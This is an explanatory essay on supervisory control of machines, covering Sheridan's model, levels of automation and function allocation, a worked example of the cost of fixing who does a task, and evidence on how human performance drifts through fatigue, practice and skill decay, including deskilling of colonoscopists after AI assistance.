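# Why supervisory control of machines fails when a person's or a machine's suitability for a task changes

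## What is supervisory control, and how does it divide work between people and machines?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, plans and assigns its work, monitors it, and intervenes from time to time. A computer does the steering, lifting or welding with its own sensors and motors. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators of power stations, chemical plants, undersea vehicles and factory robots. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea with colleagues from the 1960s onwards, and it became a standard model in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together.

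Engineers who build such a system must decide which functions people will perform and which machines will perform, a decision they call function allocation. They have usually made it once, during design, but critics object that suitability (how well a particular person or machine can do a task at a given time and in a given situation) changes. Judging that objection requires some knowledge of the model and of the rather unusual problem Sheridan first wanted it to solve.

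### The problem of the distant arm

The problem arose with remotely operated mechanical arms. Around 1945 Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed the first modern "master-slave" manipulators for handling radioactive material. The operator moved a master arm, and a slave arm inside the sealed cell copied the motion. Sheridan writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkages and closed-circuit television replaced the window into the cell, which let the operator sit any distance away.

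An operator can guide a remote arm at any distance as long as the signals come back at once. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return. An operator on earth who guides an arm there sees where it was more than a second ago, and each correction takes more than a second to arrive. An operator who keeps correcting will overshoot, see the overshoot too late and overshoot the other way. Feeding the arm's contact forces back to the operator's hand makes this worse, because the delayed push disturbs the hand that is steering. Sheridan notes that both theory and experiment showed continuous force feedback failing under delay. Operators can avoid the instability with a "move and wait" strategy, in which they make a small move, then stop and wait for the picture before moving again. This works, but it is slow. A job of forty small moves on the moon includes about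 a hundred seconds of waiting, during which nobody can catch a slipping tool.

Machines were not capable enough to fully automate work in space. Sheridan argued that many tasks there were too unpredictable for a preprogrammed device, and that others would occur only once, so a special machine for each would add too much weight and cost. Sending an astronaut was dangerous and required expensive life support.

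Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a middle course in which a computer-controlled unit at the remote site makes limited decisions of its own, under supervision from home base. The remote computer handles everything that needs a quick response, so the operator no longer has to be fast. The operator sends only goals over the slow link and receives only reports.

Supervisory control is useful even when signals return without delay, because a nearby computer reacts faster than a person when an arm is about to hit or drop something. This helped the idea spread beyond space engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied it to underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and by the 1980s engineers were applying it to cockpits and control rooms, where the operator often sits close to the process. Roboticists still use the term in its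 original sense. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, describes a spectrum from direct control, where the user drives every motion without automated help, to supervisory control, where the user and robot exchange commands and feedback at a very high level and the robot needs a good deal of intelligence of its own.

### One supervisor and two computers

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directives, which the staff turn into detailed actions, and the staff then summarize the detailed results for the manager. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager has to do. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, sets out this analogy and gives the term a strict and a broad meaning.

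In the strict sense of supervisory control, people give a computer its starting conditions, adjust it now and then and read its reports, while the computer closes a control loop on its own. It repeatedly measures the state of the world, compares this with the target and acts, as an autopilot does when holding an altitude. In the broad sense, the computer only has to transform information, for example by merging raw data into one display or expanding a short command into many detailed actions, and need not check the outcome. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor who sees and acts only through the computer may not know whether it is correcting itself.

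Sheridan's model contains two kinds of computer. The human-interactive computer communicates with the person, and the task-interactive computer sits close to the process and runs it. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), explains that the human-interactive computer interprets the person's instructions and passes them to the task-interactive computer, which carries out the feedback control and sends back signals about the state of the process. The human-interactive computer then turns those signals into something the person can read. In an airliner, pilots type the route into the flight management computer, which roughly fills the role of the human-interactive computer. The autopilot is the task-interactive computer, and it moves the control surfaces many times a minute to hold that route.

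There are two reasons to have both a human-interactive computer and a task-interactive one. First, the two may be physically separated. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) places a time delay or a narrow communication channel between them, as when the machine is on the moon. Second, a single human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, so one person can direct a whole group of machines. Sheridan suggests thinking of these machines as closely watched and frequently reprogrammed robots. He also divides the human-interactive computer's work into passing on commands and giving advice, much as an organisation has a production staff and a research staff.

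Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledge that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system, because the machines act partly on their own and the system is complex. Even with all the information, the supervisor might not be able to absorb it. Their ideal computer would therefore provide only the information needed for a given decision, alert the supervisor when something requires attention, and suggest courses of action or show their likely results. The supervisor's knowledge of the work thus comes largely from the computer.

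### The five functions and their loops

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's job into five functions: planning, instructing the computer (Sheridan elsewhere calls this teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes a flight that shows what each function involves.

The pilots are flying north towards their destination. They have *planned* an automatic landing on Runway 01, which aircraft approach from the south, and have *taught* the computer the plan by entering the data it needs. They now *monitor* the altitude, speed and track while the automation flies, perhaps changing a target speed. Then the air traffic controller tells them that a very strong wind is blowing from the south and they must land in the opposite direction, on Runway 19. They have to pass over the airport and come back, which adds at least ten minutes over mountainous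 country. Runway 19 also lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots *intervene* by disengaging the autopilot and flying the approach by hand, under time pressure. Afterwards they may *learn* from the experience and, on the next windy day, prepare for both runways before the descent.

The autopilot was still working and could land on Runway 01 as well as it could an hour earlier. Its suitability for the job had changed because the situation had changed.

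Three feedback loops connect the functions. The fastest stays within monitoring, where the supervisor sees a small deviation, adjusts a setting and checks the result. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to teaching. After taking over, for example, the pilots may program a new path and return part of the flying to the automation. The slowest loop runs from learning back to planning and may take days or months. Adjusting a setting doesn't change who does which work. During operation, work moves between people and machines mostly in the intermediate loop, which begins only when the supervisor intervenes.

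Other sources count the functions slightly differently. Sheridan's 1984 report lists six steps, adding the discovery that the machine has failed or finished. *Automation*, a short undated essay by Sheridan, has "diagnosing" instead of that step. The additions are sensible, since a person cannot intervene very effectively without noticing a problem and forming some idea of its cause.

In some systems, the person performs only some of these functions. In the nuclear power plants of the early 1980s, automatic equipment inserted control rods and injected coolant in response to extreme abnormalities, while the operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy attributed this division to a belief that people were far better than any computer at finding the best response in non-routine conditions, partly because nobody could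 write down the equations and criteria for such conditions. That judgement was about the computers of 1984. In the same workshop report, they acknowledged that engineers knew little about how best to allocate functions between people and computers.

### Ten levels and four functions

Supervisory control systems can differ in how much the machine does before the person has a say. Sheridan and Verplank described these differences with a scale of ten levels of automation for a single decision step. The version below follows Inagaki's rendering of a simplified table Sheridan published in 1992.

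| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
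| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Choosing a new approach path, one step in the runway change, shows how the levels differ. At level 2 the computer would display every available path, and at level 4 it would recommend one. At level 5 it would fly the recommended path once the pilot pressed a button. At level 6 it would start to fly that path unless the pilot objected in time. According to Inagaki, final authority passes from the person to the machine between levels 5 and 6. If the pilot is distracted and doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but flies the path it has chosen at level 6.

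Inagaki puts the collision-warning systems in airliners at level 4. They tell the pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. Some combat aircraft carry a level 6 system, which warns of an approaching collision with the ground and, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and pulls up.

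A level describes one step, then, and a landing consists of a great many steps of different kinds. "The aircraft is at level 5" is close to meaningless. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by separating four functions that a machine can take over, each with a level of its own:

- **Acquiring information.** Sensors collect data, and the system may highlight or filter it. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some airliners hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has reached about 400 feet or some 25 seconds have passed since the take-off decision speed.
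- **Analysing information.** The computer combines or extrapolates the data. A cockpit navigation display can draw an arc at the point where the aircraft will begin its descent, and redraw it when the pilot changes the plan.
- **Deciding.** The computer selects among possible actions, as the collision-warning system does when it calls for a climb.
- **Acting.** The computer carries out the choice, as an autopilot does.

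With four settings instead of one, designers can describe mixed arrangements that no single number on the ten-level scale could describe. A committee of the US National Research Council used the scheme for future air traffic control. It recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, such as radar and weather data, and kept most decisions with human controllers. Pilots carry out those decisions and hand much of the flying to autopilots.

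At the acting stage, a low level of automation is not always the cautious choice. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots responded at once to a ground-proximity warning by applying full thrust, but the speed brakes they had extended to descend were still out. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to think of a reason to want full thrust and speed brakes together.

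Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can burden the operator with new coordination work. Later critics object to the idea of levels itself. Even its defenders would agree that a level describes how the work in a given step is split, not who should do it.

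### Who should get which function

The best-known answer to that question is older than supervisory control. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), in which ten psychologists drew up a research programme for American air traffic control. They wanted general guidance on whether future systems should rely mainly on automatic equipment or on human controllers with good equipment to help them, so they compared people with machines.

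People appeared to surpass the machines of the day in detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage of information and induction. The summary of the report also lists "memory", which more or less repeats long-term storage, while the version of the list that Inagaki reproduces has the exercise of judgement instead. Machines appeared to surpass people in speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once. Engineers later nicknamed this kind of list "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

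Fitts and colleagues were more careful than their report's reputation suggests. They wrote of "present-day machines" and admitted that designers had few rules for dividing tasks between people and machines. They asked for research on how well people could be expected to perform each task and how much individuals would vary. They also urged "great caution" in assuming that people can successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these break down, which is the job of Sheridan's supervisor. They wanted engineers to consider the reverse as well, with machines monitoring people and stopping them from making dangerous mistakes.

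The Fitts list underlies *comparison allocation*, in which the designer compares people with machines on each function and gives the function to the better performer. The engineer William Rouse named this strategy and two other traditional ones in a 1991 classification that Inagaki reports. Under *leftover allocation*, the designer automates every function that technology can handle and gives people the rest. Bainbridge (1983) described the result as "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought for how to support the person doing them. Under *economic allocation*, the designer looks for the cheapest arrangement, so people keep any function that would cost more to automate than to pay someone to do.

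Only comparison takes some account of what people are good at, but all three methods produce a static allocation, a division of work that is set at design time and does not change during operation. The designer assesses relative ability, technical feasibility or cost in advance, then assigns each function to a human or a machine regardless of time or situation. Even a perfect comparison of abilities would produce a static allocation if the designer made it only once.

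Inagaki considers two functions of an airliner, lateral navigation (where it goes on the map) and vertical navigation (how it climbs and descends). A static design assigns each function to either the pilots or the automation for the whole flight, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 static designs. None is practical, because the division of work usually changes during a flight. Pilots usually perform both functions during take-off. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation, in the cruise they often hand over both, and for the descent or landing they may take one back. If each of these four phases can have any of the four divisions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to arrange a flight, and only four of them keep the same division throughout.

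### Trading and sharing control

Between those phases, the pilots use *trading of control*, in which a person and a machine take turns being responsible for a function. In *sharing of control*, they work on the same function at the same time. Both terms come from Sheridan's work, and Inagaki distinguishes three forms of sharing. In extension, one party adds to what the other can do. Power steering adds force to a driver's arms, and a pilot may add force to the controls because the autopilot's manoeuvre seems too weak. Relief lightens the person's load, for example when a lane-keeping system helps to turn the wheel. Partitioning splits a function into complementary parts, as when a driver steers while the car controls its speed.

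Whether work is partitioned or simply allocated depends on how narrowly its functions are defined. If "flying the path" is one function, a pilot who steers left and right while the automation manages the climb is sharing it. If lateral and vertical navigation are two functions, each has one performer. Trading does not have this ambiguity, because responsibility for a function of any size passes from one party to the other at some moment.

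Sheridan's model has always allowed for trading control between person and machine. Intervening often amounts to trading, as on the flight to Runway 19, where responsibility for the path passed from the autopilot to the pilots. The supervisor can change the division of work, and the designer counts on this, so the usual criticism that supervisory control fixes the division needs qualifying. But under the model the supervisor must also notice that a change is due, choose when to make it and carry it out, on top of everything else. Inagaki lists what any scheme for trading must settle: when control should pass, to whom, and who makes that decision. On the flight to Runway 19, a controller's radio call made the need for a change clear, but a pilot who is slowly tiring gets no such signal.

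In his chapter on space robots, Sheridan wrote that the question of what to control by hand and what to leave to the computer has no general solution, and that people would probably have to decide it anew in each context. He suggested a simulator at the operator's station, where the operator could try a command on a model of the robot arm before sending it to the real one.

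## What goes wrong when the division of work is fixed and abilities are not?

Critics of supervisory control argue that it divides work once, while the people and machines doing the work keep changing. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes supervisory control as the best-known method of splitting a job into tasks and allocating them. One difficulty with such methods, according to the paper, is that the suitability of a particular person or machine for a task "may vary by time and over different situations".

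The question assumes that suitability for a task changes and that Sheridan's model keeps the division of work fixed. The first assumption is fairly easy to accept, and the change of runway on Inagaki's flight is one example. The second is more doubtful, because the supervisor in Sheridan's model has the job of intervening. Even if both are true, the problem may be small, since abilities can vary a great deal without making any other division of work better.

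### How the criticism developed

Objections to how engineers allocate functions are much older than *Coactive Design*, and at first they had little to do with time. Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines was a mistake, even though every fact in the Fitts list was correct. He reasoned that an engineer can replace a person with a machine to the extent that the two are comparable, so a designer who keeps comparing them will end up designing people out of the system (recounted in de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). Fitts himself had seen the same problem in 1962. He wrote that anyone who fully understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could presumably build a device that performed it as well or better. By then he regarded his own attempt at a list as "trivial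 and somewhat misleading".

Inagaki reports that Sheridan took a milder lesson from Jordan, that we should stop comparing people with machines but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two complement each other.

In 1985, Price objected on more practical grounds that the Fitts list was too general, contained no numbers, and made no provision for tasks that people and machines do equally well or that neither does well. The missing numbers matter here because a designer who knows only that the machine is better, and not by how much, can't tell how far conditions must worsen before the person becomes the better choice. Sheridan conceded in 2002 that using the list would require data specific to each context, most of which did not exist.

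In the 1970s, a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois applied artificial intelligence to cockpits. The investigators found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action, and the Fitts list did not help resolve these conflicts. William Rouse later recalled that their frustration led them to ask why a function should belong to only one performer, when in many situations either the pilot or the computer could do it acceptably. This led them to distinguish static allocation from dynamic allocation, in which the division of work can change while the system operates.

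In 1996, the human factors researchers Hancock and Scallen called the allocation problem "chronically underspecified", because designers never know enough about future situations to describe every task in Fitts's terms and assign it accordingly. In a letter that appears in Hancock and Scallen's *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (1997), a reader agreed that dynamic allocation was far superior for complex systems, but complained that they had not said in their article who would trigger a change.

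Bradshaw and Feltovich drew on another piece by Hancock and Scallen (1998) when they wrote about robots with adjustable independence, and their colleague Johnson used their account in his own work. Along the way, a complaint about how engineers use lists during design became a complaint about what supervisors do at work. In an earlier paper, also titled *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) described Sheridan's supervisor as "statically allocating tasks" to machines. The remark about changing suitability came a little later in that paper, as a reason why researchers had moved on from deciding everything at design time. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) acknowledged that supervisory control had served its initial purpose, but argued that its "static nature" left variable allocation unaddressed. By 2014, the remark about suitability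 came directly after the definition of supervisory control.

Inagaki had made a similar case in 2003 without singling out supervisory control. Even if a designer gives people only the functions they perform better than machines, he argues, they may not stay better, because operators tire after long hours and can struggle under time pressure. The designer therefore has to decide "who does what and when", not just "who does what". In his example of aircraft navigation, each of the four fixed designs would be wrong for some phases if used for the whole flight.

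A fixed division of work can also change the abilities it depends on. In 2002, Dekker and Woods criticised the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". They argued that giving work to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that designers did not anticipate. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues already described a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot and loses some skill at flying by hand. The comparison used to assign the task would still favour the autopilot, but the pilot would be a poorer backup than the designer had assumed.

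### What a fixed choice costs

A little notation makes the argument easier to check. Let h(t, c) be the probability that the person succeeds at a task at time t in context c, and let m(t, c) be the machine's probability. Write E[ ] for the average over all the times and contexts in which the system will work, with common ones counting for more. A designer who must choose one performer for good can do no better than max(E[h], E[m]), the larger of the two averages. An arrangement that always gave the task to whichever party was better at that moment would achieve E[max(h, m)]. The loss from a fixed choice is the difference:

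**Loss = E[max(h, m)] − max(E[h], E[m])**

The loss is never negative, because the larger of h and m is always at least as large as either one. It is zero when the same party is at least as good as the other in every situation. Otherwise it equals the advantage of the party the designer left out, averaged over all situations, counting zero wherever that party has no advantage.

In an invented example, a ferry docks 100 times, 80 in clear weather and 20 in fog. Its autopilot steers by camera and docks at the first attempt 95% of the time in clear weather but only 50% in fog. The captain succeeds 85% of the time in both.

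| Who docks the ferry | Successes in 80 clear dockings | Successes in 20 foggy dockings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot always | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Captain always | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Whichever is better each time | 76 | 17 | 93 |
| Autopilot, with the captain supervising | 76 | 11 | 87 |

The best fixed choice is the autopilot, with 86 successes in 100 dockings. Switching perfectly between the autopilot and the captain would give 93. The entire difference comes from the 20 dockings in fog, where the captain's success rate is 35 percentage points higher.

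The last row puts the captain in the position of Sheridan's supervisor. The autopilot docks the ferry while the captain watches, but the captain recognises only half of the foggy dockings in time. The autopilot succeeds in five of the ten that the captain misses. The captain takes over the other ten and succeeds in only six, because someone who takes the wheel halfway through a manoeuvre does worse than someone who has steered from the start. That makes eleven successes in fog and 87 overall, so supervision recovers one of the seven lost dockings.

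If the captain noticed every foggy docking but still succeeded in only 60% of takeovers, the total would rise to 88. If the captain still noticed only half but took over without any loss of skill, the total would average 89.5, so with these numbers, practice at taking over would help more than vigilance. If the captain succeeded in only 40% of takeovers, the total would fall to 85, which is worse than with nobody watching. Each needless takeover in clear weather lowers the chance of success from 95% to 60%, so three of them in 80 clear dockings would more than cancel the gain from supervision.

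The formula also shows that variation in ability does no harm by itself. If the autopilot's success rate fell only to 86% in fog, it would still beat the captain there, and the loss would be zero. A fixed division causes a loss only when the better party changes, and the loss is large only when such cases are common or the two parties' success rates differ greatly.

### Is the charge fair to supervisory control?

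The word "static" is hard to reconcile with what Sheridan wrote, because two of the supervisor's five functions, intervening and learning, exist so that the arrangement can change. His 1992 book also described trading of control. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter, likens supervisory control to working through a talented assistant. Before stepping in, the supervisor must estimate the state of the system and decide whether it needs any additional human skill. The supervisor makes this judgement about suitability while the work is going on.

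Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a machine under supervisory control should ideally complete its tasks without human intervention. This is a fair account of what designers hope for. The ferry's captain shares that hope but stays on the bridge in case intervention is needed.

In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) sharpened the distinctions between the five concepts in the title, defined several modes in which human supervisors adapt, and suggested two parallel classifications of adaptive automation, one for direct control and one for supervisory control. Adaptive automation can exist within supervisory control, so the division of work under a supervisor may stay the same for years or change every few minutes.

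Sheridan also treated the allocation of functions as an open question. In 1997 he organised and chaired a debate on the motion that allocating functions between humans and machines "can never be done on a rational basis". Hancock and Woods spoke against the motion, according to *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998). Both defended the possibility of rational allocation, although Hancock had already criticised fixed allocation in print and Woods would soon attack the Fitts list.

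Much of the rigidity came from the people who used Sheridan's ideas. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that frequent use of a simplified list had led researchers to forget significant nuances in Sheridan and Verplank's work. The original three-page table of levels set out what the human does beside what the computer does, and its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers condensed the table to ten lines and applied it to whole systems. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, agrees that nobody intended the levels as rigid design criteria. She writes that most engineers have little training in how people interact with complex systems and want clear rules, preferably with numbers. This usually leads them to reduce or constrain the human role.

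The ferry example helps to separate a flaw in the concept of supervisory control from a flaw in its application. If the shipyard installed no manual controls for docking, the total would stay at 86 however alert the captain was. The shipyard would be to blame, because supervisory control requires a person who can intervene. If the controls were excellent and the captain still recognised fog in time in only half the cases, better displays and training might help, but the concept would be partly to blame. Under supervisory control, the person who must spot a change in suitability has stepped back from the task and sees it largely through the machine's own reports.

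Inagaki classes the switch to Runway 19 as dynamic, because work moved from the autopilot to the pilots, but not as adaptive. Adaptive allocation needs criteria for deciding whether, when and how work should move, which might refer to the operator's workload or performance, or to changes in the environment. On that flight there were no such criteria, only a call from the air traffic controller. Inagaki considers it almost useless to build a system whose allocation is dynamic but not adaptive. This seems too harsh when someone announces the change by radio, but about right when an operator has to notice a gradual change.

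Sheridan's model is dynamic in Inagaki's sense because it lets the division of work change, but it has no criteria for when to change it and leaves the timing to the supervisor's judgement. The criticism Johnson and colleagues made is therefore defensible only in a narrower form, which is that a supervisory control system will perform much like one with a fixed division if the supervisor's judgement is poor.

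### When a fixed division is right

The formula gives a loss of zero when conditions are stable, and also when they vary but one party is always at least as good. Cummings describes tasks that come close to this, such as holding an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed. People find it very hard to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their nerves and muscles take about half a second to respond. Automation easily outperforms them at this task, and no ordinary change in circumstances makes people better at it than automation. Driverless trucks that shuttle between fixed points in a mine, day and night in all weather, are another example. They follow their routes so predictably that programmers have to add some variation to stop them from wearing ruts that make the road difficult for human drivers.

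Cummings's general rule is that a routine physical skill suits automation when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Work that follows set procedures can suit automation for similar reasons. Nuclear reactors, for example, are highly automated because engineers know the rules for adjusting them and have sensors that represent the plant accurately. Route planning also follows rules, but she favours collaboration between person and computer there. A computer usually finds the quickest route, but it may lack information about an accident or a storm that makes the route slow or impassable, and a person who has that information can correct the plan. She also thought in 2014 that following a traffic officer's gestures would be extremely difficult for a driverless car. Like the Fitts list of 1951, that judgement was about the machines of its time, so a designer who relies on either has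 to keep checking whether it still holds.

A fixed division may also be best when switching causes delays or mistakes. On the ferry, a perfect takeover in fog raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points. If problems during the handover lower that chance by more than 35 points, the captain should leave the autopilot in control even in fog.

Switching also requires good estimates of h and m, which designers seldom have. If the ferry's owners got the weather backwards, and had the captain dock in clear weather and the autopilot in fog, they would get 78 successes, well below either fixed choice. This risk is a reason to take de Winter and Dodou's defence of the Fitts list seriously. They observe that the more detailed models of allocation tend to cover narrow applications, and that researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. One model from 2008 estimates a driver's workload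 from the driver's age, the car's speed and the road's curvature, then works out how long to delay messages on the car's display. De Winter and Dodou question whether the precise number it produces holds on real roads, where much else affects the driver. They prefer the crude general rule of automating a function if the machine is better at it. This is sensible as a first approximation, but it doesn't help when the better performer changes with conditions, as it does when the ferry docks in fog.

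The hardest cases for a designer are those in which conditions seem stable for years and then change. Cummings's clearest example of a task to leave to automation is keeping an aircraft in steady flight, but the automation depends on accurate sensors. On Air France flight 447, in 2009, ice caused the airspeed sensors to give false readings. The pilots could not cope with the uncertainty, which Cummings attributes to a lack of relevant knowledge and expertise, and the aircraft crashed. In the notation above, m fell suddenly, but h was also low in the conditions in which the pilots had to take over.

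## How does the suitability of a person or a machine for a task change?

False sensor readings on Air France flight 447 made the autopilot unsuitable for its task almost at once. Other changes are slower. A radiologist tires over a day, a pilot loses a skill over months, and a software company may replace a model several times a year.

Fog changes the context c in h(t, c) and m(t, c), but it doesn't change how well the captain or the autopilot performs in each kind of weather. *Drift* is a change over time t in how well a person or a machine performs the same kind of task. A designer can list the likely contexts before the ferry sails, but can find drift only by measuring performance repeatedly.

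### Hours: fatigue

Fatigue is convenient to study in radiologists who screen for breast cancer, because they make the same judgement repeatedly and hospitals later learn which women had cancer. Researchers measure the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they flag, and specificity, the share of normal mammograms they pass as normal.

*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared 197 reading assessments from workshops where radiologists read test sets in which a third of the cases were malignant. Specificity was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon. At those rates, radiologists reading 1,000 normal mammograms would raise about 173 false alarms in the earlier period and 283 in the later one.

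*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites those two figures as evidence that human experts' performance shifts over time. The full results fit a pattern of steady tiring poorly. Specificity was back at 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m., then fell to 73.95% between 4 and 6 p.m., and there was no clear effect on sensitivity. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but they compared different radiologists reading at different hours, so their data can't show that any one radiologist got worse during the morning.

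In routine screening in Norway, by contrast, radiologists' sensitivity gradually fell during the day while their specificity rose. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) reports this from 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) sorted the same number of Norwegian readings by their position in a batch, a run of mammograms with no break of 15 minutes or more. They estimate that between the 10th and the 150th image, sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9% and specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Per 1,000 readings, that is about 11 fewer false alarms and 0.3 fewer cancers found. The true sensitivity is probably lower throughout, since they counted a cancer as missed only if the second radiologist caught it.

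A radiologist could produce both changes by demanding stronger evidence before calling an image suspicious, without becoming any worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms leads readers to expect another normal one. Readers also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds at the 10th image to 23 at the 150th, but the faster reading explained only about 17% of the effect on correctly flagged cancers. If only the threshold for suspicion has changed, a reminder or a second reader may help as much as handing the work to a machine.

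Signs of tiredness are clearer in very long shifts. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between the trainees' first interpretation and the final one occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours of the shift, compared with 1% of earlier reports. Hanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2.9 million examinations of many kinds.

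Experience also seems to matter. According to AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, less experienced radiologists called back more women later in the day when they used three-dimensional mammography, while experienced radiologists did not. In *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, 69 experienced radiologists read 50 mammograms at assigned hours, and the time of day did not affect their accuracy.

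The clock is therefore a poor guide to when a particular person needs relief, and individual records are better. In a public set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They selected these nine because their accuracy fell, so the example shows that large individual declines happen but gives little evidence of how often.

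### Days: practice

People also get better at tasks, sometimes fast enough to reverse a comparison between two groups within a week. *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft* reports how long three groups took to complete a simulated drone flight. Experienced pilots averaged 179 seconds. Trainee pilots took 253 seconds on the first day and 136 on the fourth. Experienced drivers started at 408 seconds and reached 137 by the fifth day.

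A designer who tested everyone on Monday would have given the job to the experienced pilots. By Friday the drivers were faster than the pilots had been on Monday. Some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the simulated task, which would help less on a real flight. The times also varied widely within each group, so a group's average is a weak basis for assigning any one person.

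### Months: skills that people stop using

Without practice, skills decay at very different rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts for over a year. Most of this evidence comes from novices and recent graduates, and it is inconsistent. One group of trainee surgeons had completely lost the shoulder surgery skills they learned on a simulator after six months, while anaesthetists in another study retained 80% of what they had learned about airways.

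Airline pilots provide a more direct test of how supervising a machine affects the supervisor, because they keep flying while automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. The autopilot flew in one condition, and the pilots flew by hand in another. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand without the flight director, the computer display that shows a pilot which way to steer. The researchers recorded how often pilots made significant errors in speed, altitude or course.

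The pilots had kept their hand and eye skills fairly well, but not their thinking skills. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. With everything switched off, crews had to keep track mentally of where they were, where they were going and where they ought to be going. Casner told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared here.

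Comparing sixteen pilots in a simulator across levels of automation can't prove that automation caused the weakness. To show that, Casner and colleagues would have needed scores from the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft, or from a similar group who had never flown them. Navigating without a map is also harder than with one, however much a pilot practises. Still, the difference between the pilots' manual and cognitive skills matches 1970s research on pilots returning after a break, whose motor skills had survived but whose spatial awareness and memory for procedures had deteriorated within months.

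*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the Flight 447 accident report as listing the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes. The paper still treats the accident as an example of skill decay, as is often done, but a pilot who never received that training had no such skill to lose. The remedy also differs, because refresher flights only preserve skills that pilots already have.

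### Has AI made colonoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

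Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. They compared only the examinations done without AI, from about three months before the introduction and three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

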